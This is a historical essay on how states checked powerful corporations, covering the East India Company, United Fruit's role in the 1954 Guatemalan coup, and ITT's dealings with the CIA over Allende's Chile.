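Hastings came home in June 1785, and the directors unanimously thanked him for his "long, faithful and able services". Burke thought Hastings should be tried, and in February 1786 he began an inquiry in the House of Commons. The Commons voted to impeach Hastings, and the trial opened before the House of Lords in 1788. It was so fashionable that tickets sold for as much as £50.

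Burke wanted to establish whose power Hastings had been using. He read out Hastings's claim that the Company's rights over Benares came from the laws and customs of the Mughal empire, not from an Act of Parliament. If so, Parliament had no standing to judge what he had done there. Burke replied that the Company was a "subordinate sovereign power", free to act in India but answerable to the authority that had sent it. Hastings, he said, "claims the very power of that sovereign who calls him to account". Burke also denied that different rules applied in Asia, arguing that no Mughal emperor had given his officials unlimited power either.

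The trial lasted seven years, and in 1795 the Lords acquitted Hastings. Burke had expected this because the Company had so many friends in Parliament. The trial did expose the Company's conduct to the public and made it harder to argue that events in India were none of Parliament's business. Its effect on the law is less obvious. Parliament renewed the Company's charter in 1793, during the trial, but the new Act "made no material change" to how the Company governed, according to *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1922).

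### The end of the monopoly, and then of Company rule

From 1793 to 1853, Parliament passed a new Act every twenty years, when the Company's charter was running out. The 1793 Act slightly loosened the trade monopoly. In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants but left the Company its monopoly of trade with China. In 1833 it ended the Company's trading altogether. In 1853 it took away the directors' right to appoint officials and opened the Indian civil service to competition. The directors had kept this right, their most valuable privilege, for 69 years after Pitt's Act. Other merchants wanted a share of the trade, and Smith's case against monopoly had become much more widely accepted by then.

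The Company adapted fairly well to losing the Indian trade. It still had the trade in Chinese tea, and it used opium to pay for the tea without sending silver to China. China had banned imports of the drug, except as medicine, in 1729, but the Company grew it in India and smugglers took it into China. Smith had said that one body should not be both merchant and sovereign. Parliament separated the two roles by taking away the Company's trade, and after 1833 the Company had none left. It went on ruling India and paying dividends to its shareholders.

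In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers mutinied, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the war that followed. In 1858 Parliament passed the Government of India Act, which transferred rule of India from the Company to the Crown. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had worked for the Company for most of his life, wrote its petition against the change. This time the Company had little to bargain with, since the government no longer needed it for loans or trade and could take over its existing army and officials. The Company remained a legal entity until 1 June 1874.

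### Did Parliament need a crisis?

Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude that the state tended to step in only when the consequences of doing nothing had become politically hard to ignore. Seeley thought change in the Company was "strictly periodic", coming exactly every twenty years, in 1773, 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853. Ilbert uses the same five dates and treats 1784 as the one exception. On their reading, Parliament did not have to wait for a disaster, because the Company had to ask Parliament to renew its privileges. Marcuzzi and Terzi partly agree, since they describe the renewals in their advice to governments as a regular chance for the state to extract concessions.

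The year 1773 does not really belong in Seeley's series. The Company came to Parliament that year because it had run out of money, not because its charter was about to expire. Four Acts came on schedule, in 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853. The unscheduled Acts of 1773, 1784 and 1858 followed a financial collapse, a costly war and a revolt, respectively.

Nearly all the changes to who governed India came from the unscheduled Acts, while the scheduled ones ended the Company's monopoly and, in 1853, the directors' patronage. Marcuzzi and Terzi are therefore largely right about the Company's powers of government but too pessimistic about its trade. No crisis on the scale of 1772 or 1857 came before the Acts of 1813 and 1833, which took away the privilege the London merchants had wanted most in 1600. The payment of 1767 fits neither reading, since Parliament stepped in that year because the Company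 looked rich.

A renewal date gave Parliament only an opportunity to take powers away, though. The Company kept its monopoly in 1730 although rival merchants had offered better terms, and it lost very little in 1793. By 1813 the state had other ways to borrow and other merchants willing to trade. A fixed term also protected the Company between renewals, when it could accuse Parliament of breaking a bargain, as it did in 1773 and 1783. Even with the leverage that renewals provided, Parliament took forty years from the first rescue to end the Indian monopoly and another twenty to end the Chinese one.

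### Dalrymple's lesson, and what it leaves out

In August 2026 the historian William Dalrymple used the Company's story to argue that the United States could still rein in its largest technology firms. A slightly shortened version of his New York Times essay appears as DT Next's *How the worlds most powerful company was dismantled*. He writes that it took Parliament 85 years and three interventions, along with a famine, a bankruptcy and a bloody uprising, to get the Company back under control, and that legislation succeeded where Burke's prosecution had failed. He concludes that states still have the tools to master corporations and lack only the "political nerve" to use them. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* (2026) reported the essay with the same emphasis. Dalrymple sounded warier in his 2019 book on the Company. History News Network's *William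 Dalrymple’s Case Study* quotes the book's conclusion that a state can regulate a corporation, but the corporation "will use all the resources in its power to resist".

Dalrymple is good on the damage the Company did at home. In 1773 Parliament also passed the Tea Act, which let the Company ship its unsold tea directly to America, and that December protesters in Boston threw 90,000 pounds of it into the harbour. But his claim that the Act "cost Britain 13 colonies" attributes a lot to one law, because colonists had been rioting over British taxes since 1765. He also says that about 40 percent of MPs held Company stock, while Marcuzzi and Terzi, citing his earlier book, put the share at nearly a quarter.

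A bigger problem is that the essay skips the period between Hastings's acquittal and the revolt of 1857. It credits the Company's abolition with breaking its monopoly of Eastern trade, but Parliament had already ended that monopoly through Acts in 1813 and 1833. Those Acts matter for the essay's argument because they suggest that politicians need less courage to remove a privilege that is about to expire anyway.

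The essay, as DT Next printed it, does not mention the Board of Control either. Dalrymple dates the conquest of India from 1756 to 1803, so it continued for nineteen years after Parliament set up the Board and banned further conquest. By 1803 the Company had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. Parliament had gained considerable control over the Company by then, but the Company was a greater danger to Indian states than ever.

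Dalrymple concedes, though only in a parenthesis, that the transfer of 1858 brought India no benefit and that its exploitation went on "much as before". This is surely the main point for the people the Company had ruled. Power passed from the Company's directors in London to ministers there, and Indians could vote for neither. Ilbert, who had served in the government of India, dates the "gradual movement towards representative government" from 1861, but India still lacked self-government when his account ends in 1919. Famine also continued under the Crown. Cornelius Walford, writing during the famine of 1877, estimated that it had killed ten million people.

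## United Fruit in Central America, from 1899

The United Fruit Company was formed in 1899 by the merger of two American banana businesses, 25 years after the East India Company was dissolved. One of the businesses belonged to Minor Keith, who had built railways in Central America and planted bananas beside the tracks to provide freight for his trains. The new company held concessions from Central American governments, many of them dictatorships. In Guatemala, these concessions gave it control of things the state could not easily do without.

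### Concessions in Guatemala

At the start of the twentieth century, Guatemala could not afford to finish its half-built railway from the Atlantic coast towards the capital. In 1904 the dictator Manuel Estrada Cabrera gave Keith the job in return for the existing stretch with its telegraph lines, the pier at Puerto Barrios and a large grant of land. Elizabeth I had made a similar bargain with the East India Company in 1600. United Fruit later became the largest shareholder in Keith's railway company, the International Railways of Central America.

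The firm got its best terms from Jorge Ubico, who ruled from 1931 to 1944. González's *Harvest of Empire* says he did more favours for the firm than any president before him. His 1936 contract gave the firm land on the Pacific coast and exempted it from import duties and most taxes. The contract also released the firm from an earlier promise to build a new Pacific port, which other exporters could have used to avoid the long railway journey to the Atlantic.

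By the early 1950s United Fruit owned more than 550,000 acres in Guatemala, according to the historian Aaron Coy Moulton in Jamaica Gleaner's *Before Venezuela's oil, there were Guatemala's bananas* (2026). US intelligence analysts reported in 1952 that the firm controlled the only effective transport inside the country, had a virtual monopoly of Guatemala's overseas shipping, and employed more people than anyone except the government. They also thought its wages and benefits were the best in Guatemala. The State Department later published their estimate in *Foreign Relations, 1952-1954*.

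In March 1953 Guatemala's ambassador in Washington, Guillermo Toriello, complained that the railway charged United Fruit $75 a car for bananas and charged Guatemalans $575. He said his government was building a highway to the Atlantic to compete with the railway. According to Fisher's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the State Department's record of the meeting, Toriello also said that just as the government finished paving a road from the Pacific port of San José to the capital, the railway put a new charge on cargo going from its pier to the road, though it soon withdrew the charge. Toriello was arguing his own government's case, but that government presumably had some reason to build a road beside an existing railway.

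United Fruit was harder to replace as a carrier than as a grower. The analysts of 1952 concluded that if the firm left Guatemala altogether, the damage probably would not threaten the government that year unless the coffee trade also did badly. In their view, the government seemed to prefer that the firm stay, on the government's terms.

### Decree 900 and the price of idle land

A popular uprising in 1944 ended the dictatorship. The next president, Juan José Arévalo, introduced an eight-hour day and a labour code that made unions legal. Jacobo Arbenz, an army officer, won the election to succeed him and took office in 1951.

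That September, storms destroyed most of United Fruit's main plantation. The firm refused to replant unless the government made a promise about future labour costs, and it suspended about 4,000 of the plantation's 7,000 workers. A labour court ordered it to take them back with pay. When the firm refused, the authorities seized some of its property to cover the wages. The firm was threatening to withhold investment, and for once Guatemala had a court willing to rule against it.

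In June 1952 Guatemala's congress passed Decree 900, a land reform that let the government take idle land from large estates and give it to people who had none. The law exempted farms of up to 670 acres and farms of any size that the owner fully used, according to a background page from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. United Fruit had about 500,000 uncultivated acres, some of which it kept only so that competitors could not have them.

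In early 1953, Guatemala's government took 233,973 acres from United Fruit at Tiquisate, on the Pacific side. It offered $594,572 in 25-year bonds (about $2.54 an acre), while the company said the land was worth $15,854,849 (about $68 an acre). Time magazine reported both totals when Washington sent Guatemala a bill for the company's full claim.

Guatemala based its offer on the value that United Fruit had declared for tax. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2004), the firm had understated that value to avoid taxes. Toriello argued that an owner could hardly complain about receiving the price it had put on its own land. The firm knew far better than the tax office what its land was worth. Decree 900 countered that advantage by tying compensation to the declared value, so an owner who had understated the value to save tax would receive less for the land.

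The firm had a stronger complaint about the courts. When Guatemala's supreme court tried to halt the land seizures, congress removed the judges responsible, so the firm had little hope of a fair appeal. It could also cite the standard that the United States had applied to Mexico in 1938, after Mexico took over American oil companies, which was that a government could seize foreign property if it paid "adequate, effective and prompt" compensation. Time remarked that Guatemala's bonds seemed to meet only the last of these conditions.

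### The campaign in Washington

United Fruit began complaining to the US government long before it lost any land. Its executives started meeting Truman administration officials in 1945. Moulton (2023), in *Anti-Communist Bananas*, found that the State Department repeatedly stepped in to prevent discrimination against American firms, over the doubts of some of its junior officials in Guatemala. Their superiors feared that other Latin American governments would start seizing American property if Washington did not protest. United Fruit thought the department's help was not enough.

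So the firm turned to Congress and hired two well-connected lobbyists, the lawyer Thomas Corcoran and the former senator Robert La Follette Jr. In February 1949 Senator Claude Pepper called Guatemala's labour code "a machine gun aimed at the head of this American company". Two days later John McCormack used the same words in the House. Several other members of both parties repeated points from United Fruit's memoranda.

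The lobbyists presented the labour code as part of a communist plot against the United States and said much less about the firm's profits. One United Fruit official warned Samuel Zemurray, who ran the firm, that people would be confused about the real issue unless the company was "taken out of the picture". Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, supplied American journalists with material that portrayed Guatemala as a Soviet puppet. The campaign included a film, *Why the Kremlin Hates Bananas*.

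*Caribbean Blood Pacts* (Moulton 2026) gives an example of how this material reached people who were supposed to be independent of the firm. A citizen from Wisconsin asked Senator Alexander Wiley whether he was getting his information on Guatemala from United Fruit, and Wiley denied it. But Cahn, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee employee who handled Wiley's speeches, was working with Bernays and using material from the firm's allies. Wiley may have believed his denial, in which case he was captured without knowing it.

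### The plan of 1952

In 1952 the CIA prepared to arm a rebellion against Arbenz, under the code name PBFORTUNE. According to a CIA report written that October, the project began after Corcoran and another man approached the agency's director before 12 March. They wanted help for a movement led by Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled colonel, and Juan Córdova Cerna, a legal adviser to United Fruit. Their approach is the strongest evidence that the firm helped to start a plot against Guatemala's government, and it came three months before the land reform.

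On 15 July Allen Dulles, then the CIA's deputy director, and a colleague met a man they identified in their notes only as "T". They told him they favoured "a change of management" in Guatemala and thought his clients should pay for it, since the clients' interests were at stake. T replied that his clients faced legal obstacles to paying in advance. T may well have been Corcoran, and the clients United Fruit, but the State Department's index to the documents lists Corcoran under several other papers and not this one.

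Like United Fruit, the dictators of Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic pushed for a coup. Nicaragua's Anastasio Somoza boasted at a lunch with Truman that he could "knock off" Arbenz if he had 600 weapons, and he promised Castillo Armas landing craft and bombers. The Dominican Republic's Rafael Trujillo offered money and arms, and wanted four Dominican exiles in Guatemala killed in return. Moulton argues that these dictators started the plot and United Fruit backed it. This is compatible with the CIA's report, which explains how the agency got involved but does not say who first had the idea.

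The State Department was evasive. In July, CIA officials asked whether it wanted a different government in Guatemala, and it said yes. It said it would not oppose one that took power by force. When they asked whether it wanted the CIA to help, it gave an answer they took as a yes. Then, in early October, Somoza's son asked an assistant secretary of state, Edward Miller, where the "machinery" was, and the Nicaraguan and Dominican ambassadors began asking about it too. On 8 October the department told the CIA to stop. Its main worry seems to have been getting caught, since it did not object to the CIA sending the rebels money, which was easier to hide.

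At that meeting Miller recalled telling the CIA in July that supplying arms was too risky, but also that a large American company needed almost as much protection as the US government itself. He thought Latin Americans did not distinguish between the two, and that the department would have to rescue the company from any trouble it got into. On this view, United Fruit could get help without capturing anyone in government, because an attack on the firm looked like an attack on the United States.

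The department's officials were also surprised that an organisation, whose name censors have removed, was "again mixing up in a Central American revolution". The description fits United Fruit fairly well, since Zemurray had financed a coup in Honduras in 1911, when he ran a smaller banana company, but it could also fit another organisation.

### The coup of June 1954

The State Department's objection held for fourteen months. Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, with John Foster Dulles as secretary of state and his brother Allen as director of the CIA. In December 1953 Allen Dulles approved PBSUCCESS, a new operation to remove Arbenz, which received full approval in April 1954. In May, when the operation was already well under way, the Americans discovered a shipment of weapons from communist Czechoslovakia on its way to Guatemala. Many took the shipment as proof of Soviet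 influence, though the weapons turned out to be left over from Nazi Germany.

Castillo Armas invaded from Honduras in mid-June with about 150 men. Guatemala's army could easily have beaten them, but it refused to fight. Unmarked planes were attacking the capital, radio broadcasts were spreading rumours of defeat, and the CIA had bribed some officers. Many others disliked the land reform, or feared that the United States would send its own troops if the rebels lost. Arbenz resigned on 27 June. The East India Company had taken Bengal mostly with its own troops, but in Guatemala the US government supplied the planes and the money.

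Castillo Armas took power after a short series of military governments and gave United Fruit its land back. Opponents of the reforms killed union leaders and politicians. Officials counted at least four dozen deaths, but local people put the number in the hundreds. Military governments ruled for decades, and more than 150,000 people died in the civil war that followed.

### Did the firm cause the coup?

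Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer argued in *Bitter Fruit* (1982) that United Fruit played a decisive part in persuading the Eisenhower administration to overthrow Arbenz. Their case rested heavily on the firm's propaganda and its connections in government. Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed Arbenz's widow and leading Guatemalan communists, disagreed in *Shattered Hope* (1991). He found no single "convenient villain", as Kirkland puts it in a study of US military attachés in Guatemala, and gave more weight to the fear of communism.

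American officials talked as though communism mattered more to them than United Fruit did. When John Moors Cabot, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, met Toriello in 1953, he called the company's land a "subsidiary" problem that they could settle once Guatemala dealt with its communists. John Foster Dulles said shortly before the coup that the problem would remain even "if they gave a gold piece for every banana". In his memoir *Mandate for Change*, Eisenhower points to Guatemala's withdrawal from a regional organisation just before a debate on an anti-communist resolution. Officials would probably have said such things whatever their motives, so these statements are weaker evidence than they seem.

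José Manuel Fortuny, who had led Guatemala's communist party, is a better witness because he had no reason to excuse either Washington or the firm. He said the Americans "would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas". Toriello had told Cabot almost the reverse, that the campaign against Guatemala would continue as long as the reforms did, even if every communist in the country disappeared. Both men could have been right. In late 1953 a State Department official warned that Guatemala's land reform was a "powerful propaganda weapon" that could unsettle Honduras and El Salvador. That fear did not depend on who owned the land, although United Fruit lost the most from the reform.

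The communist threat in Guatemala was fairly small. According to the 1952 intelligence estimate, the country's communist party had no more than 500 members and was unlikely to take power that year. One CIA informant reported that Arbenz's hero was Franklin Roosevelt and that his reforms came from the New Deal. Gleijeses later showed that Arbenz was closer to the communists than the informant suggested, but also that Moscow did not control them. It is hard to say how much of Washington's exaggerated fear came from United Fruit, since Americans in the early 1950s could exaggerate the communist threat without the company's influence.

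Some claims about officials' personal ties to the firm are also exaggerated. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, write that Allen Dulles had sat on United Fruit's board. This looks doubtful, as the Foreign Service Journal says only that he and his brother owned shares. Dube and colleagues also write that the firm owned over 40 percent of Guatemala's land, but its 550,000 acres were about 2 percent of the country. The Cabot family's connection is better established. John Cabot's brother Thomas had headed United Fruit and been a State Department official, though at different times. John handed Toriello the American protest about the firm's land at the same meeting where he called the matter subsidiary.

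Recent work has strengthened the case that the firm mattered, mostly for the years before Eisenhower. Marshall (2024), in *The United Fruit Lobby*, presents new evidence of the firm's political influence under Truman but concludes that fear of communism was the main reason for the intervention. Moulton describes a broader coalition of dictators, Guatemalan exiles, the firm and British intelligence, whose plans the US government eventually carried out. According to a College of Wooster project's summary of his 1983 article, the political scientist Gordon Bowen pointed out that United Fruit got its land back whatever the policymakers had intended.

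United Fruit clearly wanted Arbenz gone, and its lobbyist helped bring the CIA into the 1952 plan to overthrow him. The firm is less likely to have been necessary to the 1954 coup. By then it had powerful allies with their own reasons to oppose Arbenz, and some historians think Guatemala's army might have removed him without outside help. The Eisenhower administration stopped protecting the firm after the coup, suing it for monopoly within days of Arbenz's resignation.

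### What the share prices show

Dube and colleagues looked for evidence in the stock market. They reasoned that if a plan to overthrow a government was secret, approving it should not move the share price of a company that stood to gain. They studied every CIA coup attempt for which planning documents were public and the target government had seized property from a listed multinational. These attempts were in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile.

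From official chronologies they collected 22 secret events, most of them decisions that made a coup more likely or less likely. Four concerned Guatemala: the approval of PBFORTUNE in August 1952, its cancellation that October, and the two approvals of PBSUCCESS. They then estimated a regression for daily share returns:

R = βX + γE + ε

R is the company's return on a given day, and βX is the part of it that general market movements explain. E is the company's exposure, the value of its seized assets as a share of its market value. E is zero before a secret event, and its sign is reversed for decisions that made a coup less likely. ε is the remainder. For a four-day window, 4γ is the extra gain a company would have made if all its assets had been seized.

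Averaged over the five countries, that gain was 9.4 percent. The results varied a great deal:

| Country | Secret events | Four-day gain for a fully expropriated firm | Statistically significant at the 5 percent level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo | 5 | 22.7% | No, only at 10 percent |
| Guatemala | 4 | 16.5% | Yes |
| Iran | 3 | 7.4% | Yes |
| Chile | 4 | 1.7% | No |
| Cuba | 6 | −1.4% | No |

The 16.5 percent gain is for a company that had lost everything. United Fruit's exposure was 14.8 percent, so its shares gained about 0.148 × 16.5, or 2.4 percent, in the four days after an authorisation, which is roughly $13 million on a market value of about $531 million. Dube and colleagues put the value of the seized assets at $78 million, far more than the $15.9 million that Washington demanded for the land at Tiquisate. If their figure is too high, the 16.5 percent is too low. The 2.4 percent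 still holds, because United Fruit was the only company in the Guatemalan sample and any error in its exposure cancels out when the two numbers are multiplied.

The overall result holds up under some demanding tests. Of the 22 events, 18 produced returns above the median for a quieter earlier period, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 times. Similar companies in the same industries showed no effect. Moving the dates forwards or backwards by between 5 and 40 days made the effect disappear, but dropping every day on which the New York Times mentioned both the country and its leader did not. However, Congo and Guatemala account for more than four-fifths of the 9.4 percent average, so that figure is not a good guide to any one country.

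Dube and colleagues also found that, in the four countries where the coup succeeded, the secret authorisations accounted for about three times as much of the gain as the coups themselves. In Guatemala, United Fruit's shares fell during the fighting, probably because the first junta did not want to return the firm's land, and then rose sharply when Castillo Armas's side took over. The researchers estimate that a fully expropriated company would have gained 77 percent in total from the Guatemalan coup. This estimate is less certain than the four-day one because it uses a thirteen-day effect that is not statistically significant for Guatemala.

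These are good reasons to believe that investors expected to profit from the coups and that somebody leaked the plans. The leak is not very surprising in Guatemala's case, since CIA officials had discussed the 1952 plan with T, whose clients had money at stake. But nobody knows who bought the shares. The results also suggest that companies had a motive to lobby for a coup, but they don't show that lobbying worked, and Dube and colleagues say they cannot tell whether profit was decisive for US policymakers. Share prices showed no unusual trend before the authorisations, so the CIA does not seem to have acted because the companies were doing badly on the stock market.

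### What limited the firm

Guatemala's checks on United Fruit worked reasonably well until 1954. A court had ruled for the firm's workers, Decree 900 had taken much of its idle land, and the new highway threatened its hold on transport. That year's coup removed the government behind all three, though the highway was still built. Host governments could do little to a firm if its home government was willing to overthrow them.

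The US antitrust suit was a more lasting check. The Eisenhower administration had held it back during the operation to avoid drawing attention to the company. It filed the suit in July 1954, partly to show that the coup had nothing to do with bananas, according to Moulton's Jamaica Gleaner article. United Fruit settled in 1958, agreeing to give up its shares in the railway and to create a competitor out of its own assets by 1970. It sold its Guatemalan banana business to another American company, Del Monte, in 1972.

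The settlement separated the plantations from the railway, as Guatemalan governments had wanted for years. But American law protected competition in the American banana market and gave no remedy to a foreign government that the firm had helped to undermine. It was also slow, as eighteen years passed between the suit and the sale to Del Monte. By then Guatemala was fighting a civil war.

In 1974 Honduras imposed an export tax of 50 cents on each box of bananas. United Fruit's successor, United Brands, secretly paid $1.25 million to a Honduran official, and the government halved the tax. The bribe came to light in 1975, after the company's chief executive, Eli Black, killed himself and American financial regulators began to investigate. The Honduran army removed the president within weeks, and the scandal helped bring about a US law against bribing foreign officials. The regulators' job was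 to protect United Brands' shareholders, who had a right to know where the company's money was going, and the benefit to Honduras was largely incidental.

United Fruit, now called Chiquita, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2007 to paying $1.7 million to a Colombian paramilitary group that the US government had listed as a terrorist organisation, and paid a $25 million fine. Chiquita said that the group had extorted the money by threatening its employees. In June 2024, twenty years after the payments ended, a Florida jury rejected that defence and ordered the company to pay $38.3 million to the families of eight people whom the paramilitaries had killed. In July 2025 a Colombian court sentenced seven former executives to more than eleven years in prison. The company had faced no comparable judgment over the 1928 strike at United Fruit, which Colombian troops broke by killing hundreds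 of people.

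## ITT in Chile, 1964–1973, and the reforms that followed

International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) had owned 70 percent of Chile's telephone company since 1930. In 1970 Salvador Allende, a Marxist who wanted to nationalise the telephone company, ran for president. ITT asked the US government to help stop him, much as United Fruit had against Arbenz, but unlike United Fruit, ITT offered to pay.

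We know a good deal about what ITT asked for, because a newspaper columnist published some of its papers in 1972 and the Senate then investigated twice. The second inquiry, by Senator Frank Church's committee on the intelligence agencies (the Church Committee), produced the staff report *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975). The staff worked from CIA documents and officials' testimony and called their judgements tentative.

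### An offer Washington refused

Allende had nearly won the presidency in 1958. Before the next election, in 1964, a group of American businessmen in Chile offered the US government $1.5 million to spend secretly on defeating him. The 303 Committee, a group of senior officials who approved covert operations, turned the offer down because they thought taking companies' money was neither secure nor "an honorable way of doing business".

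The US government could afford to refuse the companies' money. The CIA spent more than $2.6 million on the Christian Democrat candidate, Eduardo Frei. That paid for over half of his campaign, but nobody told him where the money came from. Although officials would not spend companies' money, they let a businessman pass some CIA money to Frei's party and present it as private.

Frei won a clear majority. The CIA later concluded in a study that without covert American help he would still have come first, but without a majority. By 1970 American companies with large interests in Chile generally knew that their government had backed Allende's opponents, so they had good reason to think it might do so again.

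### ITT's money in the 1970 election

The US government's plans for the 1970 election were more modest. In March the 40 Committee (the 303 Committee under a new name) decided not to back any one candidate and instead to run a "spoiling" propaganda campaign against Allende. That left ITT's preferred candidate, the conservative former president Jorge Alessandri, without the government's direct support.

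ITT had unusually good access to the CIA through John McCone, a former director of the agency who sat on ITT's board and was still a CIA consultant. He told Harold Geneen, ITT's head, about the American role in Chile's 1964 election. In June 1970 ITT's directors discussed the possibility that Allende would win, and McCone then spoke several times to Richard Helms, then the CIA's director. On 16 July Geneen met William Broe, head of the CIA's operations in Latin America.

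Warren, one of Broe's successors, summarised the meeting in a 1978 memorandum, *Chile*. Geneen told Broe that ITT had decided to help Alessandri, and asked whether the CIA would collect money from ITT and other firms and pass it on. If not, he wanted advice on how to do it. He thought the US government should be involved in the election because it had guaranteed ITT's investment.

ITT's stake in the Chilean telephone company was worth $153 million, and US government insurance covered two-thirds of it against expropriation (Curry, 1978, *CIA Coached Witnesses for ITT Testimony on Hill*). If Allende took the company without paying for it, the US government might owe ITT about $100 million. The insurance was supposed to encourage American firms to invest in poorer countries, but it also gave the government a financial interest in who governed them.

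Broe refused to handle the money but agreed to advise. The CIA confirmed that a man ITT had in mind was a reliable channel to Alessandri's campaign. It also advised ITT on sending money to the conservative National Party through two CIA contacts in Chile, who were receiving CIA money for the spoiling campaign. ITT passed $250,000 to the campaign and $100,000 to the party. Other American companies gave about $350,000 more, with the CIA's knowledge but without its help.

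These were large sums for the time. The CIA itself spent between $800,000 and $1 million on Chile's election. It estimated that Cuba gave Allende's campaign about $350,000, roughly what ITT spent, and that the Soviet Union gave an unknown amount.

The CIA kept to the 1964 rule by refusing ITT's money, but its advice to the company largely defeated the rule's purpose. American policy in 1970 forbade the agency to support a single candidate, yet it was helping ITT to support Alessandri. The Church Committee's staff thought this arrangement carried all the dangers of exposure with few of the usual safeguards. For example, the CIA's station chief in Santiago told the US ambassador that the agency was advising ITT on Alessandri's campaign, but not that it was helping ITT to pay the National Party. The staff asked whether anyone had authorised this help, and left the question open.

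It is also unclear who first suggested the payments. Warren's memorandum calls it a "myth" that the CIA sought ITT's help, and says that ITT started the conversation through McCone. But the Church Committee found that before McCone's telephone call, a CIA officer in Santiago had told ITT's representatives that Alessandri could use some money, and had suggested a way of getting it to him. In June, ITT's directors were already worrying about the election, so they hardly needed the CIA to give them the idea. But the officer's remark suggests that the agency was less reluctant than Warren implied.

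Despite the money, Allende came first on 4 September with 36.3 percent of the vote, about 39,000 votes ahead of Alessandri. Since nobody had a majority, Chile's Congress had to choose between the two men on 24 October.

### The CIA asks ITT for help

On 9 September Geneen told McCone that he was prepared to put up as much as $1 million for any government plan to unite the Chilean Congress against Allende. McCone took the offer to Helms and to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Neither of them replied. (Elsewhere in their report, the Church Committee's staff describe an ITT offer of $1 million before the election, which the CIA rejected. ITT may have made the offer twice, or the staff may have mixed up the dates.)

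On 15 September Nixon ordered Helms to keep Allende out of office, by a military coup if necessary, without telling the ambassador or the State and Defense Departments. Helms's notes of the meeting include the phrase "Make the economy scream". Geneen's offer six days earlier may not have prompted the order, since the 40 Committee had already met to discuss Allende's victory on 8 September, the day before Geneen spoke to McCone. Nixon's government also had its own reasons to oppose Allende. Kissinger told reporters on 16 September that a communist Chile could affect Argentina, Peru and Bolivia. The Church Committee's staff thought the more extreme fears were unfounded but did not doubt that officials held them.

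The coup attempt failed. The CIA encouraged two groups of Chilean officers who planned to begin by kidnapping the army's commander, General René Schneider, because he would not let the army interfere in politics. One group shot him on 22 October and he died. The CIA had withdrawn its support for that group's plans a week earlier and had given three guns to the other group. Two days after the shooting, Chile's Congress chose Allende by 153 votes to 35.

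Meanwhile, on 29 September, the 40 Committee agreed to ask American companies to put economic pressure on Chile, hoping that a crisis would push the army into acting. Broe met Edward Gerrity, ITT's senior vice president for corporate relations, and suggested ways to speed up economic disorder. According to CIA documents, ITT took note of the idea but did not actively respond. According to the Church Committee's chronology, ITT rejected it. The staff give no reason, but ITT still had a telephone network to run in Chile, and the crisis would probably have damaged it.

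McCone later played down Broe's approach. When senators asked him whether Broe had exceeded his orders, he said he thought Broe was "exploring", according to the CIA's *Text of Senate ITT Hearings 20, 21 and 22 March 1973* (1973), an internal review of the testimony. But Broe was evidently carrying out a policy, since the 40 Committee had just decided to seek companies' help and Helms had told a CIA officer to see ITT that day.

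ITT and the CIA each wanted to use the other, ITT in July and the CIA by the end of September, but each turned down the other's more ambitious request. They worked together only on the payments to Alessandri's side, which suited both and required little commitment from either. "Capture" doesn't describe the whole relationship well, because the CIA refused ITT too often. McCone's role comes closest to capture. He used contacts and knowledge from his time at the CIA to help a company on whose board he sat, and the Church Committee's staff thought this gave the appearance of an "improperly close relationship".

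### Expropriation, the leak and the coup

Allende's government took over management of the telephone company on 29 September 1971. ITT then sent the White House an eighteen-point plan to make sure that Allende would not "get through the crucial next six months". The White House rejected it. The Church Committee's chronology puts this plan in October 1970, but October 1971 is the usual date and makes more sense, because in October 1970 Allende was not yet president and ITT had not lost control of anything.

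By then the US government was already doing much of what an angry investor could have wanted. American development aid to Chile fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971. The Inter-American Development Bank, where the United States could block many loans, lent Chile $46 million in 1970 and $2 million in 1972. Short-term credit from American lenders dropped from about $300 million to about $30 million. Late in 1972, Chile's economics ministry estimated that almost a third of the diesel trucks at the Chuquicamata copper mine were out of use because they lacked parts or tyres.

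Some of this was an ordinary response to Chile's worsening finances, but the Church Committee's staff thought that political opposition to Allende was the main reason for American policy. The United States also wanted compensation for American companies. Chile had nationalised American-owned copper mines in 1971 and deducted so much for past "excess profits" that it told some of the owners they owed it money. Copper mattered far more to Chile's economy than telephones did, so Nixon's government would have quarrelled with Allende over American property even if ITT had never gone there.

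On 21 and 22 March 1972, the columnist Jack Anderson published extracts from ITT's papers describing the company's efforts to stop Allende. Nobody has established who gave him the papers. Curry's unnamed sources suspected Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, or his assistants, but Anderson denied that it was Fulbright.

The papers may exaggerate ITT's influence. Jack Blum, a lawyer on the Senate's first inquiry, recalls in Tax Justice Network's *The Corruption Diaries* that Geneen expected every department to show a return on its costs. ITT's public relations staff could not point to sales, so they wrote memos about their achievements, which Blum thinks contained "more than a little bit of puffery". His warning applies mostly to claims about what ITT's staff had persuaded others to do. The CIA kept its own record of the payments to Alessandri's side, so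 the evidence for those payments does not depend on the memos.

The leak helped Allende politically. On 12 May 1972 he proposed a constitutional amendment to expropriate ITT's share of the telephone company. An ITT executive, Hal Hendrix, had met a CIA officer the day before. According to the officer's account, Hanke's *Meeting with Hal Hendrix, 11 May 1972* (1972), ITT's representative in the region believed that Allende wanted Congress to reject the proposal so that he could call a referendum on ITT, which he "could not possibly lose".

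ITT was still involved in Chilean politics. Both it and the CIA had been giving money to people connected with *El Mercurio*, the main opposition newspaper. The CIA spent about $1.5 million on the paper in these years. By May 1972 ITT was behind with a second payment of $100,000 to the group around the Edwards family, which owned the paper. Hendrix planned to ask his superiors to resume the payments.

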